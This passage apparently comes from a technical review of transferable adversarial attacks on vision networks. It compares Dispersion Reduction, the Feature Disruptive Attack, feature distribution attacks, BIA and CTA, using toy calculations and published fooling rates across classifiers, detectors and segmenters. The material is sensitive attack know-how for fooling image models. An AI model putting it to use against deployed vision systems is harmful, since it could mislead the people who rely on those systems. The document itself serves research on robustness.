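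Dispersion Reduction would stop once all four activations equalled 1.5, but the Feature Disruptive Attack still has a gradient of (−0.67, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22) at that point. Another step along this gradient gives (0.83, 1.72, 1.72, 1.72), so the channel that was originally strongest becomes the weakest.

The last column below gives the cosine distance from the clean map, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

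| Activations | Standard deviation, which DR lowers | Objective that the Feature Disruptive Attack raises | Cosine distance from the clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1, 0) | 1.73 | −1.04 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| (0.3, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9) | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.64 |

The reversed map can change the label where the flat one can't. Suppose a classifier with no bias has weights of (1, 0, 0, 0) for the correct class and (0, 0, 0, 1) for a rival. The two classes tie on the flat map, but on the reversed one the rival scores 1.9 and the correct class 0.3. Multiplying all four activations by the same number leaves the objective unchanged, so unlike in DR, shrinking them all equally doesn't help the attack.

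Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *Supplementary for FDA*, tested how much dividing activations at their mean matters. They adapted GD-UAP, which raises all activations, to single images and ran both attacks directly on five classifiers with a budget of 8. The Feature Disruptive Attack changed the label of every image on all five. The adapted GD-UAP nearly matched it on VGG-16, but changed 76.1% of labels on ResNet-152 and 48.2% on PNASNet. The exact threshold mattered less. On Inception-v3, a single mean for the whole layer worked as well as a separate mean for each position, while a median for each position lowered the fooling rate from 100% to 95%.

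### What output-loss attacks leave behind

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack after finding that output-loss attacks change the label but leave much of the image's content in the deep features. Their most direct evidence comes from feature inversion, which searches for an image whose features match a given set. If the recovered image resembles the original photograph, the features still contain its content. On VGG-16 and Inception-v3, images recovered from the features of a PGD-altered photograph looked very similar to those recovered from the clean one. After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the object was no longer recognisable in the images recovered from deep layers. Only a few of these inversions were published, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

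They compared clean and altered features at the input to the last layer, over 1,000 images with a budget of 8 and ten steps. They ran PGD with three different output losses. The first raises the loss for the predicted label, the second pushes the runner-up above the top class, and the third targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table also gives the new label's average rank before the attack and the old label's average rank after it, among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

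| Attack | Cosine distance, ResNet-152 | Cosine distance, Inception-v3 | New label's rank before, ResNet-152 | Old label's rank after, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, predicted label | 0.49 | 0.51 | 41 | 427 |
| PGD, runner-up | 0.37 | 0.41 | 33 | 85 |
| PGD, least likely label | 0.60 | 0.49 | 969 | 307 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.81 | 0.55 | 594 | 686 |

The ranks show two ways an output-loss attack can be shallow. PGD on the predicted label tends to move an image to a class that the network already ranked high, such as another breed of dog. PGD towards the least likely label picks an unrelated class but leaves the old label higher in the ranking. The Feature Disruptive Attack does well on both measures, although PGD towards the least likely label is better at reaching an unrelated class, as expected from its aim.

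The cosine distances support a weaker claim than the inversions. PGD's distances of around 0.5 mean that it also changes the last features considerably, and on Inception-v3 the Feature Disruptive Attack's distance is only 0.04 larger than that of the best PGD variant. With 20 steps and a budget of 16, PGD towards the least likely label produced larger distances than the Feature Disruptive Attack on two of the five networks, 0.54 against 0.50 on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 0.87 against 0.85 on PNASNet.

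The difference is far larger in a captioning test. Show and Tell, which writes one-sentence descriptions of photographs, uses an Inception-v3 that its developers trained for a further two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues used the ordinary Inception-v3 to make altered images, gave them to Show and Tell, and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

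| Input to the captioner | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.2 |
| PGD, predicted label | 48.0 |
| PGD, least likely label | 47.1 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.9 |
| White noise instead of an image | 2.8 |

After the Feature Disruptive Attack, the captions were hardly better than captions for white noise, while after the output-loss attacks they kept nearly half their original score. Yet the attacks had produced almost equal cosine distances on Inception-v3, so cosine distance seems to be a poor guide to how much usable content remains. The attacker in this test has the network the captioner was developed from, though not the captioner. This is much easier than attacking a model with an unknown backbone, so the result is little evidence of how well the attack would transfer to one.

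Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, gave similar results. One method takes a photograph's content from a classifier's deep features. It still produced normal pictures from photographs altered by PGD, but badly damaged ones from photographs altered by the Feature Disruptive Attack. A faster method trains a network to redraw the picture in a single pass, and Ganeshan and colleagues attacked this network directly. PGD with cross-entropy can't do this because the network has no class scores. They argue that PGD therefore can't attack the network, but an attacker could run PGD on another loss, such as the difference between the redrawn pictures before and after the attack. Both tests consist of example pictures without numerical scores.

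### Damage to one network and transfer to others

The tests above measure damage to the same network that supplied the gradients, except for captioning and the first style-transfer method. The supplement also reports fooling rates from a small test of transfer between classifiers, with a budget of 16 and ten steps.

| Surrogate and target | PGD, predicted label | PGD, least likely label | MI-FGSM | Feature Disruptive Attack |
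|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 68.1% | 9.5% | 90% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16 to PNASNet | 65.6% | 4.2% | 88% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 | 32.5% | 9.4% | 61% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-152 to PNASNet | 25.7% | 3.6% | 52% | 44.1% |

The Feature Disruptive Attack beats plain PGD by 18 to 24 points, but MI-FGSM beats it in three of the four cases. Ganeshan and colleagues describe their attack and MI-FGSM as on a par, and point out that MI-FGSM was designed for transfer. That description is fair for VGG-16 but generous to their attack for ResNet-152, where MI-FGSM leads by 4 and 8 points. They report no results for their attack with momentum and no comparison with DIM.

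Large changes to a surrogate's features don't guarantee transfer. On VGG-16, with the same budget but 20 steps, PGD towards the least likely label moved the last features by a cosine distance of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for PGD on the predicted label. Yet the least-likely-label attack fooled Inception-v3 only 9.5% of the time, while the predicted-label attack fooled it 68.1% of the time. Targeting one particular wrong class probably leads the search to features that only the surrogate associates with that class.

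The attack can also fail on the network that supplies the gradients. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist PGD, it changed only 7% of labels with a budget of 8, while PGD with the runner-up loss changed 29%. With a budget of 16, the rates were 32% and 70%.

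## Objectives built on the feature distribution of each class

An attacker who raises or lowers a mean or standard deviation can cause an error but can't choose which one, because these statistics contain nothing about any particular class. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), Inkawhich, Liang, Carin and Chen replaced the statistic with a learned model of each class's features. Their feature distribution attack (FDA, the same abbreviation as Ganeshan and colleagues' method) can target a particular wrong class, but the attacker needs labelled images and has to train extra networks.

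### A classifier for one layer and one class

The attacker picks a layer $l$ of the surrogate and a class $c$ that the altered image should be mistaken for. They run labelled images through the surrogate as far as layer $l$ and train a small auxiliary classifier to tell the feature maps of class $c$ from all others. The surrogate's weights stay fixed. The auxiliary classifier outputs a probability, and the attacker changes the pixels to raise it:

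$$\max_{x'} \; p(c \mid f_l(x')) \quad \text{within the perturbation budget } \varepsilon.$$

The search itself works like MI-FGSM, with ten signed steps and momentum, but the loss is $-\log p$ from the auxiliary classifier.

On the toy map (4, 1, 1, 0), suppose the auxiliary classifier for dogs applies the weights (−1, 0, 0, 1) and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sum is −4 and the probability is 0.02. Three steps along the gradient of $\log p$ change the map to (1.57, 1, 1, 2.43) and raise the probability to 0.70. If the classifier for foxes has weights (−1, 1, 0, 0), three steps from the original map towards the fox class give (1.90, 3.10, 1, 0) and a probability of 0.77. DR would move the map towards (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) whichever class the attacker targeted, and both classifiers give that map a probability of 0.5.

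The word "distribution" is a little loose here because the auxiliary classifier estimates how likely the class is given the features, rather than how common the features are within the class. If half of its training examples are dogs, a probability of 0.9 means that the features are nine times as likely in an image of a dog as in other images. The features may still be very rare in real photographs, so a high probability at one layer doesn't guarantee that later layers will treat the image as a dog.

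Training takes a lot of compute because every combination of layer and class needs its own classifier. The first experiments covered ten classes at 38 layers across three surrogates, which required 380 classifiers. Each had two hidden layers of 200 units. At the layer that worked best in ResNet-50, the feature map has about 200,000 activations, so one classifier has about 40 million weights, more than ResNet-50 itself.

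### Moving away from the clean features

Two variants of the attack add a second aim. One also lowers the probability of the image's original class. The other pushes the features away from their clean values:

$$\max_{x'} \; p(c \mid f_l(x')) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2}.$$

The researchers set $\eta$ to one millionth. For the toy map's move towards dog, the fraction is 0.81, so the term adds 0.00000081 to a probability of 0.70. Despite its small size, the term multiplied the share of images that the target model assigned to the chosen class by 1.7 to 2.3 in their main test.

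The likely reason is that the first term's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1 - p$, while momentum gives every new gradient the same weight, however small. Once the auxiliary classifier is almost certain, even a very weak gradient from the distance term can set the direction of a full-sized step. If so, the attack first moves the features into the chosen class and then uses the remaining steps to push them further from where they started.

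### Success on other networks

Each attack was built on one surrogate network (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 or a VGG-19 with batch normalisation) and tested on the other two. The targeted success rate is the share of images that the target model assigned to the chosen class. With the distance term and the best layer, it averaged 34% for attacks built on DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and 2.3% for VGG-19.

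The best layer for a given surrogate was the same for both targets, so an attacker could find it with their own networks. In DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, that layer was about three quarters of the way through the network, deeper than the middle layers that suited DR and DA. Attacks on early layers caused many errors but seldom led to the class the attacker chose.

The researchers then trained auxiliary classifiers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the best layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each image. The perturbation budget was 16. Each table cell gives the error rate on the target model and then the targeted success rate.

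| Surrogate and target | PGD towards the class | MI-FGSM towards the class | Feature distribution attack | With the original class lowered | With the distance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 23.1% / 0.3% | 48.6% / 1.4% | 64.9% / 15.5% | 91.9% / 21.7% | 81.2% / 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 21.4% / 0.6% | 45.5% / 2.2% | 64.3% / 18.1% | 91.9% / 23.4% | 81.7% / 30.9% |
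| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 20.2% / 0.5% | 44.3% / 2.9% | 56.4% / 12.6% | 87.3% / 15.9% | 82.6% / 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 22.4% / 0.3% | 46.7% / 1.3% | 54.6% / 6.9% | 85.3% / 10.2% | 78.9% / 15.9% |

The learned model of a class is much less useful when the attacker will accept any error. In a separate test with VGG-19 as the target, lowering the probability of the original class without choosing a new one often did worse than MI-FGSM. Adding the distance term gave an average error rate of 79% with a budget of 8, which was 27 points above the best output-loss attack. But when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate, the distance term alone, without the auxiliary classifier, did slightly better. An attacker who only wants errors may therefore gain little from the labels and training that the classifier requires.

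### Measuring disruption layer by layer

The auxiliary classifiers also offer a way to follow an attack through a network. The researchers define the disruption at a layer as the rise in the chosen class's probability there:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p(c \mid f_l(x')) - p(c \mid f_l(x)).$$

For example, if the probability at some layer is 0.01 for the clean image and 0.81 for the altered one, the disruption is 0.80. Researchers can apply the same measure to the target model, which the attack never used, if they have auxiliary classifiers for it too.

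MI-FGSM strongly disrupted the last layers of the surrogate but caused little disruption in the target model. Attacks on an early layer disrupted the early layers, but the effect faded with depth. The attacks that transferred best targeted layers about three quarters of the way through, and they strongly disrupted most layers of both networks.

The researchers attribute this to a change in what features represent from layer to layer. They compared the class probabilities from each layer's auxiliary classifiers with those from the surrogate's own output. Agreement was low in early layers and began to rise sharply just after the best layer for transfer. They argue that features up to that point describe the images, while later features are increasingly specific to how that particular network classifies them.

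Disruption only measures movement towards the chosen class, so a low value doesn't mean that the features stayed the same. MI-FGSM causes very little measured disruption in the target models, yet it made them misclassify nearly half of the images. DR could flatten a feature map completely and still score close to zero. The measure also favours the feature distribution attack, which maximises a similar quantity. Disruption in the target model is better evidence, because the attack had no access to that network.

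### Why VGG-19 was a poor surrogate

VGG-19's failure is surprising because the smaller VGG-16 was the best surrogate for DR. VGG-19 was also weak in the disruption results, where attacks made on it never raised the chosen class's probability in a target model by more than about 40 points, compared with about 80 for the other two surrogates.

To look for a cause, the researchers measured how well each layer separates the classes. They counted how many tiny attack steps an image needs before an auxiliary classifier assigns 99.9% probability to the image's own class, and how many before another classifier assigns that probability to a different class. Separability is the second average minus the first, so averages of 30 and 80 steps give a separability of 50. VGG-19's features were much less separable than those of the other two networks. Where classes overlap, moving an image towards one of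 them doesn't clearly move it away from the rest.

DR doesn't need separable classes because it doesn't target a class. The gap between VGG-19 and the other surrogates was also mainly in targeted success. On ResNet-50, the class-based attack beat the best baseline by 15 points in error rate but only 2 points in targeted success. On DenseNet-121, the margins were 14 and 32 points.

Other studies mostly support this distinction. *TREND* (2020) found that VGG networks, including a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, were better sources than ResNets for untargeted PGD attacks. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found VGG-16 to be a weak surrogate for targeted attacks that used only the network's output. Against DenseNet-121, its best attack succeeded on 13.2% of images when VGG-16 was the surrogate and 72.5% when ResNet-50 was. The paper suggests that skip connections, which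 VGG networks lack, help attacks transfer. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), however, found VGG-16 and VGG-19 to be the best sources for targeted attacks as well, but it used a looser standard that only required the chosen class to be among the target network's top five predictions.

DR attacked the seventh convolutional layer of VGG-16, while the search in VGG-19 skipped the first eight on the grounds that perturbing them had very little effect on classification. DR's results with VGG-16 cast doubt on that reason, at least for attacks in which any error counts as success.

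### Several layers and an output loss

Features that look like the chosen class at one layer can lose the resemblance before the output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, therefore attacked up to five layers together and added the surrogate's own cross-entropy loss for the chosen class:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\left[\,p(c \mid f_l(x')) + \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert_2}\right] - \gamma\, J(x', c).$$

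Here $N$ is the number of layers and $\gamma$ is 0.0001. Using 200 images and one target model, they chose the best single layer, then repeatedly added the layer that worked best with those already chosen. They used the same layers for every other target. They also replaced the auxiliary classifiers with small convolutional networks, which cut the classifier's size at ResNet-50's best layer from about 40 million weights to about 1.3 million.

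The table averages their results over eight pairs of networks, with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates. Each pair's score comes from 75,000 attacks, all with a budget of 16 and ten steps. SGM changes how much of the gradient passes through skip connections.

| Attack | Error rate | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 48.6% | 2.2% |
| MI-FGSM with SGM | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Feature distribution, one layer | 89.8% | 18.0% |
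| Feature distribution, five layers | 93.2% | 36.7% |
| One layer and output loss | 85.5% | 34.1% |
| Five layers and output loss | 90.6% | 46.9% |

Adding either the output loss or extra layers roughly doubles targeted success, and adding both does better than either alone. The output loss contributes far more in combination than its 2.2% targeted success when used alone would suggest. A possible reason is that, with one layer and no output loss, disruption fell sharply in the last few layers of both networks, even though the middle features looked almost certain to belong to the chosen class. The output loss raised disruption in those last layers, and the extra layers raised it elsewhere. However, including the output loss slightly lowers the overall error rate, by 3 or 4 points.

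Inkawhich and colleagues also compared the multi-layer attack, using a single surrogate, with MI-FGSM, which attacked the outputs of up to five surrogates at once. The multi-layer attack worked better by a wide margin in almost every case. Adding surrogates helped MI-FGSM most when they belonged to the target's family.

Adding the output loss can also make an attack less successful. When the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the target models had only 15 broader ones, adding it to the five-layer attack cut targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3% on one target model. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' class boundaries differed too much for the surrogate's output to be useful.

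### Stronger output-loss baselines

Ten steps of MI-FGSM was a weak baseline for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues showed that output-loss attacks do much better with random resizing, more steps and a simpler loss, the logit of the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, their attack's success rate was 29.3% after 20 steps, 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy instead of the logit, the success rate after 300 steps was 42.6%.

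They attribute the difference to a vanishing gradient. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the chosen class's logit is $p_c - 1$, which approaches zero as $p_c$, the surrogate's probability for that class, approaches 1. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. This can't be the whole reason, because signed steps ignore the gradient's overall size. The gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy lowers the logits of rival classes too, which may use part of the budget on distinctions specific to the surrogate.

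A direct comparison exists only for images that start as random noise and have no perturbation budget, because the code for the multi-layer attack was not public at the time. The first two rows below are from Inkawhich and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhao and colleagues. All four attacks ran for 200 steps with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on VGG-16 |
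|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| Four feature layers and output loss | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy with resizing and smoothing | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Logit loss with resizing and smoothing | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Both rows use the same number of steps, so that can't explain the rise from 10.1% to 69.3%. Most of the gain probably comes from random resizing, which helped a great deal by itself in Zhao and colleagues' other tests, while smoothing alone made little difference. The multi-layer attack used neither, so the comparison doesn't show that its objective is worse, but it does show that the earlier tenfold and twentyfold leads over output-loss attacks were due in large part to a weak baseline.

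### Using the two objectives in turn

A feature objective can still improve these stronger attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) runs an output-loss attack for 160 steps, then fine-tunes the image for ten steps at a single feature layer. The second stage needs no auxiliary classifiers because it weights activations by their importance, much as FIA does. It raises the features that support the chosen class and, with a fifth of the weight, lowers those that support the original one. The fine-tuning tended to circle a good region instead of settling in its centre, so the final image is a weighted average of the intermediate ones.

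They compared this with 200 steps of the output-loss attack alone, on 12 pairs of classifiers with a budget of 16. Fine-tuning raised average targeted success from 9.8% to 24.6% for cross-entropy and from 21.7% to 30.4% for the logit loss. Success also rose for the three other output losses they tried. The gain on a single pair could be much larger. With cross-entropy, fine-tuning raised the success of attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%. VGG-16 remained a weak surrogate even after fine-tuning, with at most 19.8% success on any target.

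## Tests on networks trained for other datasets and tasks

Most of the targets so far recognise everyday objects, and many were trained on the same photographs as the surrogate. But an attacker may want to fool a network that classifies aircraft or reads house numbers, without knowing anything about it. Several later papers tested such attacks with DR among the baselines, and DR mostly did badly.

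Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond ImageNet Attack*, 2022) used only ImageNet photographs and ImageNet classifiers to attack networks for seven other datasets. Four of these have broad classes. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, and SVHN contains small photographs of digits from house numbers. The other three are fine-grained, with classes for bird species, car models and aircraft variants. The perturbation budget was 10, and PGD, DIM and DR all ran for 100 steps of size 4, the settings from DR's original tests.

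The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack, averaged over four surrogates (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169). The ImageNet row covers only VGG-16 and DenseNet-169 and leaves out each surrogate's score on its own images.

| Target dataset | Clean | PGD | DIM | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 82.4% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 43.5% |
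| STL-10 | 77.6% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0% | 94.3% | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 86.9% | 78.9% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.6% | 88.4% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 92.1% | 82.1% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet | 74.4% | 42.4% | 16.8% | 56.9% |

On the broad-class datasets, DR beat PGD in all 16 combinations of surrogate and dataset. It beat DIM in 10 of them, but did worse than DIM on SVHN with every surrogate. On the fine-grained datasets, DIM cut average accuracy from 90.9% to 69.1%, while DR cut it only to 84.0%, making DR slightly less effective than PGD (83.1%).

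The ImageNet row compares DR with output-loss attacks on public classifiers, which the original experiments did not do. PGD did more damage than DR in 11 of the 12 cases, and DIM did more in all 12. Images made on VGG-16 left the similar VGG-19 with 43.6% accuracy under DR and 4.3% under PGD. DR was weak even on VGG-16, the network that supplied the gradients, leaving it with 21.0% accuracy, compared with 2.5% under PGD.

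An output loss probably helps most when the target makes similar distinctions to the surrogate. The ImageNet targets have the same 1,000 classes as the surrogates, and the fine-grained networks use large backbones that developers usually pretrain on ImageNet. The networks for the broad-class datasets probably have less in common with the surrogates, so DR loses little by ignoring the class labels there. But all three attacks are fairly weak on these networks. Even on CIFAR-10, where DR had its largest lead over DIM, the network still classified three quarters of the images correctly.

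### A generator in place of a search

Zhang and colleagues' own method, the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA), doesn't search for pixel changes one image at a time. It trains a second network, a generator, that takes any image and produces an altered version in a single pass, which the attacker then clips to the budget. Training takes one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs. For each photograph $x$, the surrogate computes middle-layer features for the clean version and for the generator's version $G_\theta(x)$, and training adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ to lower the cosine similarity between them:

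$$\min_\theta \; \frac{f_k(G_\theta(x)) \cdot f_k(x)}{\lVert f_k(G_\theta(x)) \rVert_2 \, \lVert f_k(x) \rVert_2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as making the features "featureless", as Lu and colleagues did for DR, but flattening the features does not minimize this objective. Flattening the toy map (4, 1, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.71, while changing it to (0, 0, 0, 3) lowers the similarity to 0, the minimum for activations that can't be negative. Halving every activation leaves the similarity at 1. The objective therefore rewards suppressing active features and activating inactive ones, which makes it closer to the Feature Disruptive Attack than to DR.

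Datasets also differ in brightness and contrast. The pixel values of ImageNet photographs vary about twice as much as those of SVHN, for instance. One variant of BIA imitates such differences by rescaling both versions of the photograph at random before passing them to the surrogate:

$$\text{RN}(x) = \sigma \cdot \frac{x - \mu'}{\sigma'} + \mu.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation for each colour. For red, they are 0.485 and 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker draws $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ from normal distributions with means of 0.50 and 0.75, respectively, and a standard deviation of 0.08. With $\mu' = 0.5$ and $\sigma' = 0.75$, red values of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.39 and 0.58, so the photograph loses about 70% of its contrast. Another variant gives more weight to positions where the average activation over all channels is high, which tend to lie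 on the object.

The next table compares these generators with three attacks that search for a perturbation separately for each image. SSP, like the distance attack on conv3.3, pushes the features away from their clean values. CDA uses the same generator architecture as BIA but trains the generator with an output loss. The scores are again average accuracies after the attack.

| Attack | Method | Objective | Broad classes | Fine-grained | ImageNet |
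|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Search | Output loss | 72.2% | 69.1% | 16.8% |
| DR | Search | Standard deviation | 70.9% | 84.0% | 56.9% |
| SSP | Search | Distance from clean features | 69.3% | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| CDA | Generator | Output loss | 67.8% | 63.2% | 25.8% |
| BIA | Generator | Cosine similarity | 62.8% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| BIA, random rescaling | Generator | Cosine similarity | 60.1% | 39.3% | 14.3% |
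| BIA, weighted positions | Generator | Cosine similarity | 63.0% | 36.4% | 15.4% |

BIA beats DR by up to 37 points, but this gap may not come only from their different objectives. BIA trains a generator on over a million photographs, which may average out quirks that DR's search on a single image would exploit. CDA also trains a generator, so comparing it with BIA removes most of this difference. BIA's feature objective left accuracy 17 points lower than CDA did on the fine-grained datasets and about 5 points lower on the other two groups, although CDA did slightly better on the broad classes when DenseNet-169 was the surrogate.

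SSP is the fairest comparison for DR, since both optimize each image separately, use internal features and need no labels. SSP leads by only 2 points on the broad-class datasets, but by 22 on the fine-grained ones and 33 on ImageNet. The two attacks may have used different layers, which could explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that DR is weaker because its objective is the standard deviation, not because it attacks internal features or lacks a generator.

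The best layer for a generator depended on the target. In general, deep layers gave stronger attacks on other ImageNet networks, and shallow or middle layers gave stronger attacks on other datasets. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a shallow layer worked better for datasets with broad classes, a middle layer for fine-grained datasets and a deep layer for ImageNet. Always using the same layer will weaken the attack on some targets, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target can't tell which layer to choose.

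Using several surrogates also helped BIA, though it had hardly helped DR. Training the generator on all four networks instead of VGG-16 alone cut the accuracy of one bird classifier from 53% to 29%, but cut CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 57% to 55%. The amount of training data probably matters too. A generator trained on 5,794 bird photographs left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82.6%, but it also used a different surrogate, which may have contributed to the weaker result.

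An objective based on the mean compared better with SSP in a different test. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested several attacks on classifiers built on encoders, which are networks that learn to turn images into features without labels. Averaged over six kinds of encoder, Fast Feature Fool succeeded on 48.8% of images, SSP on 48.7%, and the universal patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on 45.8%. Many encoders are public, so an attacker may already have a large part of such a classifier, which makes it easier to attack than an unknown network.

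### Moving a network's attention

Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Cross-Task Attack*, argue that DR is weak because feature extractors, or backbones, vary greatly between tasks and models. Their attack, CTA, instead targets the image regions that networks rely on. It finds these regions with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a network's last convolutional layer by their effect on a chosen output and sums them into a heat map.

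The attacker computes heat maps of the clean image for a classifier, a detector and a segmentation network, averages them and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting this map $C$ from 1 gives high values to regions that all three networks neglect. The attacker then trains a generator so that the altered image's heat map $A$, computed on a ResNet-50, matches the neglected regions:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \big( (1 - C_{ij}) - A_{ij}(x') \big)^2.$$

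Ignoring the rescaling, if the three networks assign values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to a position on a cow, the average is 0.8 and the target for the altered image is 0.2. A patch of grass with an average of 0.1 would have a target of 0.9.

Zeng and colleagues compared CTA with DR, random noise and an output-loss attack that combines several ways to improve transfer. These include gradient smoothing and random changes to the image's frequencies, scale and size. The table gives the scores with a budget of 16.

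| Target and score | Clean | Noise | DR | Combined output-loss attack | CTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, accuracy | 72.9% | 65.7% | 46.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, accuracy | 80.8% | 72.1% | 64.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| YOLOv3, mAP | 59.4 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, mAP | 51.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
| DeepLabv3, mIoU | 76.3 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN, mIoU | 70.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

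CTA beat DR on every target, but it used information that DR did not. Its generator was trained on PASCAL VOC photographs with the help of a detector and a segmentation network, and the detection and segmentation tests used photographs from the same collection. The combined attack is a fairer comparison because it uses a classification loss. It still beat DR by 11 and 12 points on the detectors and by about 21 points on both segmentation networks, which is further evidence against Lu and colleagues' view that output-loss attacks transfer poorly between tasks.

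The classification scores are harder to trust. With a budget of 10, CTA reduced Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy to 0.7% but VGG-19's only to 26.5%, although Inception networks usually resist transferred images better than VGG networks.

The results don't support Zeng and colleagues' explanation for DR's weakness either. An output-loss attack must also change features, so large differences between feature extractors should have weakened the combined attack too. SSP and BIA disrupt internal features directly, and they transferred much better than DR in the tests on other datasets.

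DR was also far less effective here than in its original tests. With the same budget, it left Faster R-CNN with an average mAP of 5.5 in those tests, instead of 30.9. The detectors were trained differently, and the small images in the original tests may have lowered the scores even without an attack.

The noise column provides a control that the original tests lacked. With a budget of 16, DR did clearly more damage than noise on all six targets. With a budget of 10, it was hardly better than noise on VGG-19, leaving 67.4% accuracy compared with 70.1%. It was slightly worse than noise on an FCN trained to resist attacks, leaving an mIoU of 58.7 compared with 57.9. The tests on other datasets also used a budget of 10, so they may understate the damage DR can do with the larger budget that Lu and colleagues used for their main results. Other researchers added random blurring of the image during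 the search, which strengthened DR by less than 2 points on each target in the table.

### Output and feature losses across tasks

*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has no results for DR but gives a cleaner comparison of output and feature losses. It reports tests of six kinds of generator on the fine-grained datasets, two segmentation networks and two detectors. All six used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. They included CDA, which uses an output loss, and BIA. A third, PDCL, also uses CLIP, a model that links images with text.

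Jeong and colleagues added the same training technique to each generator. They had noticed that the outlines of objects survive in a generator's early blocks of layers and blur in later ones, where most of the perturbation forms. To preserve the outlines, they keep a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose weights are a running average:

$$\theta'_t = 0.999\,\theta'_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t.$$

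Averaging smooths out short-lived changes in the weights. An extra loss penalizes the generator when the cosine similarity between its early features and the teacher's falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a similarity of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.1 before weighting, and a similarity of 0.7 adds nothing. The loss on the surrogate stays the same, and producing an altered image takes no longer than before.

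The table shows the results for three of the six generators, with and without the teacher. The detection score is mAP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union with the real object's box is at least 0.5.

| Attack | Fine-grained accuracy | Segmentation, mIoU | Detection, mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| CDA | 69.9% | 22.9 | 29.5 |
| CDA with teacher | 54.8% | 22.7 | 28.8 |
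| BIA | 51.1% | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| BIA with teacher | 47.1% | 23.4 | 24.5 |
| PDCL | 43.9% | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| PDCL with teacher | 43.1% | 24.2 | 24.2 |

BIA did much better than CDA on the fine-grained datasets, but CDA did slightly better overall on segmentation. This was only because of SegFormer, a transformer, which CDA left with an mIoU of 20.2 and BIA with 25.6. On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, BIA lowered the mIoU to 23.9 and CDA to 25.6. BIA was also ahead by 4 to 5 points on both detectors. A feature loss can therefore help an attack transfer between tasks, but an output loss from an ordinary classifier can do about as well. Even without the teacher, all six generators cut both the segmentation and the detection scores by more than half.

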